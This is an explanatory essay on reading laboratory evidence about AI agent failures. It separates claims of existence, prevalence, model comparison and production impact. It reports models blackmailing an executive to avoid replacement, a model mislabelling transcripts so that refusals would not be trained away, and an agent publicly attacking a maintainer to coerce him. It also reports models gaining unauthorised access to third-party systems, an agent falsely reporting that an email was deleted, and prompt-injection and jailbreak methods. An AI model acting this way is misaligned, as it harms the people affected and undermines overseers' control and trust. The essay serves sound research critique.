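# What laboratory findings about AI agent vulnerabilities show about prevalence, model comparison and production impact

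## One laboratory finding and the four claims made from it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, over several steps. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent may open a mailbox, work out which messages need a reply, write the replies and send them, with nobody checking in between. The model itself only produces text. Other software, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions, passes the results back, and supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and permissions. One current example is OpenClaw, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes as a harness that gives agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. Much of what can go wrong depends on the harness. For example, a model can email a company's accounts to a stranger only if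 the harness lets it send emails rather than just draft them.

Much of the evidence about how agents fail comes from tests in which researchers build the environment themselves, such as an invented company with a mailbox of invented messages and a fixed list of tasks. A failure in such a test is a lab-scale finding. These findings are useful because they can reveal a weakness, such as an agent leaking invoices, before it costs a real company money. But they usually include the percentage of runs that failed, and people who later see that number tend to take it for a fact about agents in general.

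Some of these tests involve an attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the email as the same kind of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them. The attacker can sometimes do this just by sending an email, without breaking into any system. In other tests there is no attacker, and the agent does the harm while pursuing a goal its operator gave it. One of these was the 2025 blackmail study, which set off most of the headlines discussed below.

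### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and seven co-authors. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the researchers invented a company and placed 16 language models in it. Seven were Anthropic's own, and the rest came from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness, and it could read company email and send its own.

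The model then learned from the emails that the company was dropping its national focus for a "global perspective", which threatened the model's goal, and would immediately replace the model with an updated version. It also learned that the executive in charge was hiding an extramarital affair, which gave it leverage. The scenario left it few other options, since according to the material it read, the company's decision makers were unavailable and writing to them would not change their minds.

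A run counted as harmful only if two checks both flagged it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, read the response and judged whether it was attempted blackmail. A text-matching program then looked for the right email address and for threatening words. A model that reasoned about blackmail but sent nothing should not have scored as a failure.

The researchers ran each model 100 times, according to Futurism. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs, according to *Good Models, Bad Choices*. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goals as a control, the models behaved harmlessly except in one case.

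The authors acknowledged that the setup was artificial. "We forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," they wrote in a passage Nolan quotes, adding that real deployments typically offer more nuanced alternatives. They called a further scenario, in which the model could leave the executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". They reported seeing no evidence of such behaviour in the real world, but still cautioned against giving current models tools and sensitive information with little oversight.

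### What later models score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the same test, meaning no blackmail, while Opus 4 blackmailed at a rate of up to 96%. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a prompting method, independently re-ran the blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful output in 48 attempts. The paper cites this result as a reason for harder, less public scenarios.

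How Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate to zero is more informative than the result itself. Training on prompts very similar to the test could reduce blackmail considerably, but it did not improve the model's conduct on a separate, broader assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came close to zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind but still misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models did. Other training, on material that looked nothing like the test, carried over better. In one such dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

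The run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic declined to report that model's full results on this suite of tests because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage.

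### From a rate to a headline

Press coverage of the study got the figures mostly right, and several articles quoted the study's caveats at length. But the headlines used the figures to support a different kind of claim from the one the study made.

Some articles treat the laboratory rate as a general frequency. Nolan's article opens by stating that most leading models turn to unethical means when their goals or existence are under threat, which covers any threat in any setting. It doesn't mention until several paragraphs later that the test closed off the models' other options, a condition essential to its design. By May 2026, the denominator had also changed. Palat wrote, in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?*, that blackmail occurred "in up to 96% of relevant scenarios", but the 96% was a share of repeated runs of one scenario. It doesn't show how a model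 would behave in other scenarios.

News reports ranked the models just as quickly. Dataconomy (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had "the lowest rate among the tested models", at 79%. The study had tested 16 models, but DeepSeek-R1 was the lowest of the five in the chart behind the much-quoted figures. The chart's caption on Fox News states that it covers five models. iAfrica also reported on a model outside the chart, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which blackmailed in only 12% of runs in a modified version of the test. The same article suggested that low rates for two OpenAI models might reflect the company's alignment strategies.

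The forecast appears in the titles of two articles. The researchers reported what 16 models did in a simulation, but *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* (Harvey, 2025) refers to all models and uses the future tense. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* (Zeff, 2025) also uses the future tense, although the article reports Anthropic's view that the behaviour is not typical of how people use current models.

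Good results can be misread in the same way. When Anthropic published its perfect scores, heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem "is now considered solved". But the 0% blackmail rate on this test, like the 96% rate, does not measure how often blackmail happens in offices.

### The criticism from the UK AI Security Institute

The most developed criticism of this kind of research came a month after the study. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts produced wonderful anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, all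 at the UK AI Security Institute, think that scenario writers may be influencing language models in a similar way.

The critics point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary materials, the story precluded other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that models can generate harmful behaviour. It shows rather little about their propensity to do so, or about how common such behaviour would be in the world, because nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation. The critics also think that much of the result's apparent significance comes from the cover story. A model that wavers between two desserts after receiving conflicting instructions about them would display formally the same behaviour as many models in scheming papers, but newspapers would not report it. They also object to phrases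 such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", because an actor can play a gangster well without wanting to hurt anyone.

The point about contrivance is valid, and the researchers behind the blackmail study had already conceded its premise. The broader charge that scheming research lacks control conditions fits this study less well, since the blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed the threat. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. But that control doesn't show how much the blackmail depended on the lack of alternatives. To test Summerfield and colleagues' objection, researchers would need to keep the threat and give the model somebody to write to.

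Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect. One is that anecdotes are enough when the concern is worst cases. They reply that without replication nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke. That is fair in general, but it has limited force against a study with 100 runs per model. Another objection is that high stakes justify a low standard of evidence. They seem right to reply that the severity of a possible outcome is not evidence that it will happen. Severity may well be a reason, though, to take precautions before the evidence is in.

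Their answer to a third objection, that the capability for harm creates enough risk by itself, is weaker. They respond that the risk is of a different order if the model is fully compliant, because "you can tell them what to do". But if an agent reads email from strangers, the strangers can also tell it what to do, and indirect prompt injection works by exploiting that compliance.

Lynch and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply. The closest thing to a reply is the summer 2026 follow-up, which has the same first author and describes new failures found by deliberately searching simulated deployments for them. The follow-up states that these are not real-world incidents, and that 20 runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models by rate.

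The follow-up also contains an experiment much closer to what the critics had asked for. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed only the stated use of the label. When "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Reversing the consequence lowered the figure to 16.7%. This is good evidence about what drives the behaviour in this setting, but no evidence about how many labelling systems in use have the problem.

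### Four claims and the question each one answers

People who argued about the blackmail study were often arguing about different claims. Four of these claims should be kept separate because each needs different evidence.

An existence claim is a claim that a system can fail in a particular way under particular conditions. The blackmail study supports its existence claim about as well as a simulation can, with 16 models, many runs, a two-part check and a control. The contrived scenario does not weaken the claim, because the conditions are part of it. Summerfield and colleagues do not dispute the existence claim.

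A prevalence claim needs a defined population, such as a set of systems, sessions or web pages, and the researchers did not sample real deployments. To turn their 96% into a frequency in use, one would have to know how often an agent learns that it is about to be replaced, holds a damaging secret about the person responsible, can send email unsupervised and sees no other way out. The researchers did not estimate that or claim to. The same gap weakens a more optimistic claim. *Good Models, Bad Choices* takes the absence of blackmail outside the laboratory as a sign that alignment methods keep models in check under real conditions. That may be right, but an absence of reports depends on how many agents were ever in such a position and on whether anyone was looking.

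A comparison claim is about whether one model, or family of models, is more vulnerable than another. Drawing one from a table of rates is harder than it looks, because the ranking can change with the scenario. In the blackmail study, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the five charted models. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it did worst in the scenario with the emergency alert, leaving the executive to die in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Ranking companies is even harder, because it requires deciding which model's rate represents the company. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs. iAfrica reported that the researchers left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because both misinterpreted the prompt, and that the two models blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs of an adjusted test.

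The remaining claim, about production impact, concerns the harm this failure causes, or will cause, in systems that people really use. That harm depends on more than how often the failure occurs, since a frequent failure may do none if a clerk catches the email before it goes out, while even a rare one may ruin somebody. Evidence for this claim has to come at least partly from outside the laboratory, and a little exists. Lynch and colleagues cite the case of an autonomous OpenClaw agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a software library. When a human maintainer turned the change down, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. The incident resembles the blackmail scenario enough to be worrying, but nobody can derive a rate of harm from a single case.

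AI models have also caused harm in ways that the blackmail study did not simulate and that its blackmail rates would not have predicted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, none involving blackmail, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

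### An invented example: the invoice agent

An invented example makes the four claims easier to tell apart. Suppose a firm has an email agent that runs on a language model called model A. Testers write ten task variants, or versions of an ordinary office job, such as summarising the morning's mail or finding a delivery date. In every variant, the mailbox contains one message, planted by the testers, that tells the agent to forward an invoice to an outside address. This is a test of indirect prompt injection, with the testers playing the attacker.

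They run each variant ten times, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. A run fails if the agent forwards the invoice, and 30 of the 100 runs fail. The firm, the agent and all the numbers are invented.

Here are four sentences that somebody might write on the strength of that result.

| Claim | Sentence about the invented test |
|---|---|
| Existence | In this test, the email agent running model A forwarded an invoice because a planted message told it to. |
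| Prevalence | Email agents forward invoices to attackers 30% of the time. |
| Comparison | Model A is more vulnerable to planted messages than its competitors. |
| Production impact | Firms that use model A will lose money to invoice fraud. |

The invented test supports the claim about existence as written. It doesn't support the claim about prevalence, because the testers planted a message in every mailbox and so learned nothing about how often such messages appear in real ones. It tested only model A, so it can't show how that model compares with others. It also doesn't show any financial loss, because the invoices went to an address that belonged to the testers.

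## Establishing that the failure exists

A claim such as "this email agent does not forward invoices to strangers" covers every run of the agent, including the runs nobody has tried, so a single run in which the agent forwards an invoice to a stranger refutes it. This is true even if the testers picked the task because they expected trouble, or tried forty wordings and kept the one that worked. Testers need a random sample only when they want to estimate how often the agent fails, because hand-picked cases can make that proportion look too high or too low.

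A counterexample must fall within the claim it is meant to disprove. If a developer claims only that an agent is safe when strangers can't message it, a failure caused by a stranger's message doesn't disprove that claim. Most of the work of establishing a failure is therefore finding out exactly what failed, under which conditions and why.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent example of this reasoning in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat platform. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies. Shapira and colleagues write that their goal "was not to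 statistically estimate failure rates", and that demonstrating a vulnerability takes only "a single concrete counterexample".

The researchers gave an agent called Jarvis an invented owner and put that owner's social security number, bank account and medical details into ordinary emails in the mailbox. A researcher who was not the owner asked for the social security number, and the agent refused. When he asked for the full emails instead, the agent sent them with nothing removed. This single case is enough to refute any claim that this agent, set up in this way, keeps its owner's private data from other people, though measuring how often it fails would require many more attempts.

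One of the eleven cases is a success, in which two agents helped each other download research papers, so eleven is not a count of vulnerabilities. The team also did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

### What "realistic" has to include

According to the abstract, the findings establish vulnerabilities "in realistic deployment settings". The agents had unrestricted shell access, so they could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. In the web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that these permissions differ from OpenClaw's defaults and that they did not implement OpenClaw's security recommendations. Under those recommendations, people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to the agent through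 channels like Discord. Shapira and colleagues call their setup "homebrewed". In the setup section of the first version, from 23 February, they list the same permissions without mentioning the defaults or the recommendations, so a reader of that section could easily assume the permissions were standard.

The word "realistic" is still defensible in one sense. The agents used real email and chat, the researchers talked to them freely over days, and agents on the open internet will certainly meet hostile strangers. People also ignore security recommendations, so somebody is probably running an agent much like these. But readers of an abstract are likely to take "realistic" to mean "typical", and the study provides no evidence of what is typical. It also can't show that OpenClaw is unsafe when used as recommended, because the researchers didn't use it that way.

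Each case depended on only some of these conditions. Jarvis only had to read a mailbox and answer a stranger, so its unrestricted shell access probably made little difference, but keeping strangers off the chat server would have prevented the exchange. In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent, Ash, accepted the false identity and deleted its memory and configuration files, which it could do only because it had permission to change them.

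A good existence claim includes the conditions the failure needed. For this failure, the claim might be: "An OpenClaw agent running Kimi K2.5, with permission to change its own files, deleted its memory on the instructions of a stranger who used its owner's display name in a new private channel." Dropping any part of that sentence would extend the claim to systems or situations the researchers didn't test.

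### Checking a single failure

In the same study, two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose, and got two agents to reply to each other for about an hour before the agents stopped by themselves. The first incident is almost no evidence of a failure, because a user kept the conversation going, but the deliberate test does support a claim about wasted resources.

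A few checks catch most mistakes of this kind, and they are easiest to do in a fixed order. The first is to record the exact configuration: the versions of the model and the harness, the instructions, the tools and permissions, and everything the agent could read. This is harder for an agent with a memory. Shapira and colleagues' agents could edit their own instructions, and the team upgraded OpenClaw during the study, so an agent that failed in the second week was a slightly different system from the one that started in the first. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that reason before acting, avoids this problem by starting each of its 1,200 runs in a fresh container, a clean and isolated copy of the software environment.

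Next, the testers should repeat the same test. Two runs of one task often have different outcomes, especially when the model reasons at length before it acts. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that two runs of the same prompt injection task had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases for several models without such reasoning, and in 65% to 94% with it. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, finding the more likely outcome with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs per task. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next piece of text, helps but doesn't guarantee identical runs. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a scenario that took a different number of steps in two runs at that setting.

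If an agent forwards an invoice in only one of twenty runs, the failure still exists, but the report should give the results of all twenty so that a reader who tries it twice and doesn't see the failure isn't misled. A failure that never recurs under the recorded configuration is more suspect, because something outside the record may have caused it, as the user did in the apparent loop.

The third check is a control test without the attack. In the invented example of the invoice agent, the existence claim was that the agent forwarded an invoice *because* of a planted message. If the testers remove the message and the agent still forwards invoices, perhaps because it has misread an old instruction about the firm's accountant, the failure is real but it isn't prompt injection.

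In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) show that controls can also narrow down the cause. They asked coding agents to answer questions from a store of files that contained a forged record. In some runs a strong model searched the files itself, and in others it had to delegate the search to a sub-agent running on a cheaper model. When the forgery was a note claiming that an archivist had corrected a misreading, the strong model in Anthropic's Claude Code gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it searched the files itself and 20 of 180 when it delegated. In OpenAI's Codex the numbers were 0 and 44.

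In Wang and Mannby's tests, the weakness of the sub-agent reading the files mattered far more than delegation itself. When they repeated the delegation with no forgery in the files, neither product gave a wrong answer in 180 questions. When they kept the forgery but made the sub-agent as strong as the model in charge, failures fell to 0 for one product and 1 for the other. They suspect that a model that delegates loses the chance to check the original record, but they call this a hypothesis because they haven't run the experiment that would force or forbid such a check.

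Their headline is broader than their results in another respect. They write that strong models reading alone made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but that total covers only some of the forgeries. When the forgery was an official-looking correction notice, the strong model in Codex gave the forged answer to 172 of 180 questions without any sub-agent, so delegation could hardly have made its results worse.

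After the control, somebody has to check what the judge (the person, program or model that decides whether a run failed) counted. An agent's account of what it did is poor evidence. In the first case study in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. A judge that read only Ash's report would have wrongly recorded the email as deleted.

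Better judges check the state of the system after the run. In AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, a program checks whether an email was sent or money was moved, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, a reviewer read every transcript and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole malicious task. The control runs also help, because any "failure" recorded when there was no attack is a false alarm by the judge. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* had no false alarms in its first experiment, but assumed the same for two later ones without measuring it. A person checking the run behind the claim is enough to establish that a failure exists, although how often judges err matters a great deal when measuring its rate.

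### Details that should not matter

The fifth check is to change features of the test that should not affect the result, such as the order in which the software lists the agent's tools, and see whether the result changes. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) did this most thoroughly in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, using 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, a public set of tests. In each case, the agent has two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

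A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran on a server configured to return the same output for the same input. Repeating the run gave the same 400 verdicts. Changing the hash seed, a number Python uses when it arranges certain collections in memory, changed 59 of them, even though the model, tasks and attacks stayed the same.

The cause was benchmark code that collects the tool names in a Python set. A set has no fixed order, so the seed decides where the attacker's tool appears in the list that the model reads. Across seven models, Bounite and Iklassov found 5,439 comparisons in which two seeds produced the same tool order for a case, and the two verdicts matched every time.

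Sorting the tool list alphabetically makes the runs repeatable, but it also puts every attacker tool first. In this benchmark, the attacker tools' names start with a capital letter, the harmless tools' names are in lower case, and the computer sorts capitals first. Of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 193 succeeded with the sorted list and 118 with the same list reversed. A tester who used only one of these orders would have got the same number every time and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the order.

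Each of the 59 attacks succeeded under one of the two seeds, so this does not refute the existence claim. But if an attack works only when the attacker's tool comes first, the claim should include the tool's position as a condition. If real attackers can choose that position, it is also part of the attack.

Bounite and Iklassov also propose a test, which they call TARE, for deciding when a measured effect is too large to blame on such details. Suppose that a developer adds a defence, and the attack success rate (here, the share of the 400 attacks that succeed) goes down. The testers run both the defended and the undefended agent under a second seed and count how many verdicts change for each. One changed verdict can move an agent's success rate by at most one case in 400. In the worst case, all the changes push the difference between the two agents in the same direction. The test therefore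 attributes the effect to the defence only if, under both seeds,

|Δ| > m₁ + m₂

where Δ is the difference between the two success rates, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares of verdicts that changed for the defended and the undefended agent.

One of the defences repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under the other. Switching seeds changed 44 verdicts with the defence and 59 without it, which gave a margin of 103/400, or 25.8 points, far larger than either reduction. A different defence, which wraps the task in a warning, did exceed the margin on Mistral-Nemo-12B, where it lowered the success rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points against a margin of 6.2.

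Passing this test makes the seed an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't rule out details that nobody varied or show that the agent has become safer. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, 76 of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped ended without the agent calling any tool. In those cases the agent had largely stopped working, so it couldn't carry out the attack.

The test also misses real effects because it treats every changed verdict as the worst case. In a preplanned test of the task-repeating defence under eight new random tool orders, Bounite and Iklassov found that it lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B every time, by 4.8 points on average. Their closest analysis also covers only one benchmark and open models of modest size. When they ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through a commercial service, 13.8% of its verdicts changed between identical runs, so they could not tell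 how much the seed mattered.

Varying a detail is informative only if the task stays the same. An evaluator who checks this only by replaying the original solution can reject valid variants and keep invalid ones. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) compared replay with a fuller set of checks. When the researchers disabled the tool that the original solution relied on, the replay failed in all 16 cases, although the agent could still do the task by another route and all 16 variants were valid. When they expanded the task's outcome, the replay worked in all 16 cases, but none of the variants was valid.

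### Whether the behaviour breaches a permission

The last check is whether the behavior counts as a failure. An agent may consistently do something alarming without breaking any rule its owner has set.

In the preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) searched 67 public repositories of agent software for operations that could do damage, such as running commands or deleting files, and found 23,866. How dangerous such an operation is depends mostly on the code around it. For example, three agent tools may contain the same line that runs a command. In the first, text from the agent reaches that line directly. The second replaces the text with a fixed value first, and the third checks it against a list of allowed commands.

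Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours, taken from 13 of the repositories, under controlled conditions. Only one met the criteria for a vulnerability, and another was still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 behaviours were real, but protections or limits on use kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. Cui picked the cases for targeted reproduction and did not sample them at random, so one in 22 is not an estimate of how many agent behaviours are vulnerabilities. The result does show how much a report can overstate the number of vulnerabilities if it counts every reproduced behaviour as one.

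The same distinction applies to *Agents of Chaos*. The agents carried out most of the strangers' requests, including requests to list files or find a way to put an image on the web. If an owner has never told the agent whom it may serve, listing files for a stranger is careless but may not break any rule, but sending out the owner's social security number is a breach by any sensible standard. Some other cases fall in between, and a report on them needs to state which rule the agent broke.

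In the invented invoice example, the firm may well allow its agent to forward invoices when an employee asks. That permission doesn't extend to strangers who write to the mailbox, so the agent breaches it by forwarding an invoice on a stranger's instructions. If the firm's mail server blocks unknown addresses, the existence claim should be that the agent tried to forward the invoice. The later steps towards harm cover whether the invoice left the firm.

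### When the attack fails

A successful attack shows that a system can fail in a certain way, but a failed attack doesn't show that it can't, because a different attack may succeed.

The false display name that fooled Ash failed when the researcher first used it, in a channel where Ash had already marked the requests as suspicious. Ash compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them tried a new channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. If the team had stopped a day sooner, it might have reported that Ash could recognise impostors. In another case, a researcher planted instructions in a shared document that Ash had agreed to follow. Ash refused about half the time, but after each refusal the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using Ash's own explanation, and Ash eventually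 complied in every case.

Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's defences. The agent may never have opened the message containing the attack, so *What Counts as the Same Task?* separately records whether the planted text reached the model. The agent may also not be capable of doing what the attacker wants. To check this, AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails at that too, its failure to carry out the attack is not evidence that its defences work.

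Bounite and Iklassov describe four runs in which the server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem. The benchmark still reported an attack success rate of 0%, the same score a perfectly secure agent would get. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

An agent that resists one attack many times in well-run tests may still be vulnerable to another. In Wang and Mannby's tests, Codex with a cheaper sub-agent resisted one kind of forgery, in which several later sources repeat the same false statement, in all 180 runs. They calculate that this forgery's true success rate is probably no higher than 2%. But the false archivist's note succeeded in 44 of 180 runs on the same product with the same kind of sub-agent. The 2% limit accounts for chance variation in the tests of the first forgery and doesn't apply to other attacks.

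*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what such attackers can do. The team attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. They adapted their methods to each defence and also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to find attacks by hand. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. The team checked the successful attacks manually to make sure that they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

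The original papers' measurements may well have been correct. The papers usually tested defences against a fixed collection of known attacks, or against automated attacks not designed for the defence in question, and those attacks did fail. The mistake was to treat those failures as evidence about attackers who know the defence and can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures can't be compared across defences. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop a casual attacker.

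Suppose the invented firm adds a filter to its email agent, and the testers' planted messages stop working in all ten task variants. If the testers confirm that the agent read its mail and still did its ordinary work, the firm can say that the filter stopped those messages in those tasks. It can't say that the agent no longer forwards invoices to strangers, because messages that nobody has written yet might still work.

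## Saying what the measured success rate is a rate of

Testers who find that an agent can fail usually report how often it did. For attacks, that number is the attack success rate (ASR), which is 30% in the invented invoice test. Readers often can't compare ASRs from one paper to the next, because papers use the same name for quite different quantities. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found a lack of "universally comparable metrics beyond attack success rate", which suggests that ASRs are comparable.

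Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain the problem in the most detail in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Their examples are jailbreaks of chatbots, but they expect the same ideas to apply to other attacks.

### The estimate and the estimand

In a drug trial, the survival rate among the patients estimates the survival rate in a wider group of patients. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) in the same way. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. For an ASR, it is a probability that has no definite value until the testers have made several choices.

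| Part | What it means | In the invented invoice test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which outcomes count as a successful attack | The agent sends an invoice to an outside address on a stranger's instructions |
| Goal distribution | What attackers want, and how often they want each thing | Diverting invoices from agents that do ordinary office jobs |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows, controls and can try | One message planted in the mailbox |
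| Aggregation | How the results of single runs become one number | Every run counts equally |
| Estimand | The probability that these choices define | The chance that the agent forwards the invoice in one run of such a job |
| Estimate | The number the test produced | 30 of 100 runs, or 30% |

In the jailbreak studies, a goal is a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website. For an agent, the distribution also has to cover the task the agent is doing when it encounters the attack, since the same planted message may work during one task and fail during another.

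Test conditions alone can greatly change the measured success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest attack already in the AgentDojo test environment succeeded 11% of the time, which is the rate for an attacker who reuses a published attack. A team then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model and tried them on other tasks it had held back. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time, so that rate applies to an attacker who studies the target first.

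Testers never observe the success criterion or the goal distribution directly, so they use a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of tasks in place of the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore consider a comparison of ASRs meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands would make sense even if the testers knew both exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures its estimand.

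Their example of incoherence is a trial that compares three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't improve the comparison. Confidence intervals and significance tests can't fix this kind of mistake because they deal only with chance variation. A precise definition isn't enough either. Testers could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

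### One try or 392

Conceptual coherence most often fails because of aggregation. Chouldechova and colleagues' main case is a 2023 jailbreak paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The models it tested are now outdated, but it is still the clearest example of the mistake. Huang's team compared its own method with an established one, GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a harmful request. The new method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next words. The paper reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for GCG.

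For each request, GCG ran for 500 steps and then got one response from the model. The new method took eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising of them for the judge. GCG's 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the new method's 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds.

The difference between these two quantities is easy to work out. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

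P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, a request that succeeds on only 1% of single tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new method may still be better than GCG, but we can't tell from the two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

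They also re-ran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 harmful requests and taking 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed at around 0.2 under almost all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also moved others from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker gets 49 tries.

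In an extreme case, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate for a single try is 20%, and after 49 tries, 20% of the requests have still succeeded at least once. If each request instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the single-try rate is the same, but after 49 tries practically every request has succeeded at least once.

So a sophisticated attack's high at-least-once rate may be due mostly to the number of tries. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues and sent each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had scored 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others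 had scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who reports an at-least-once rate for a new attack should have to show that the attack does better than plain repetition.

### The same effect in agents

NIST ran a similar test on its agent, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When NIST tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

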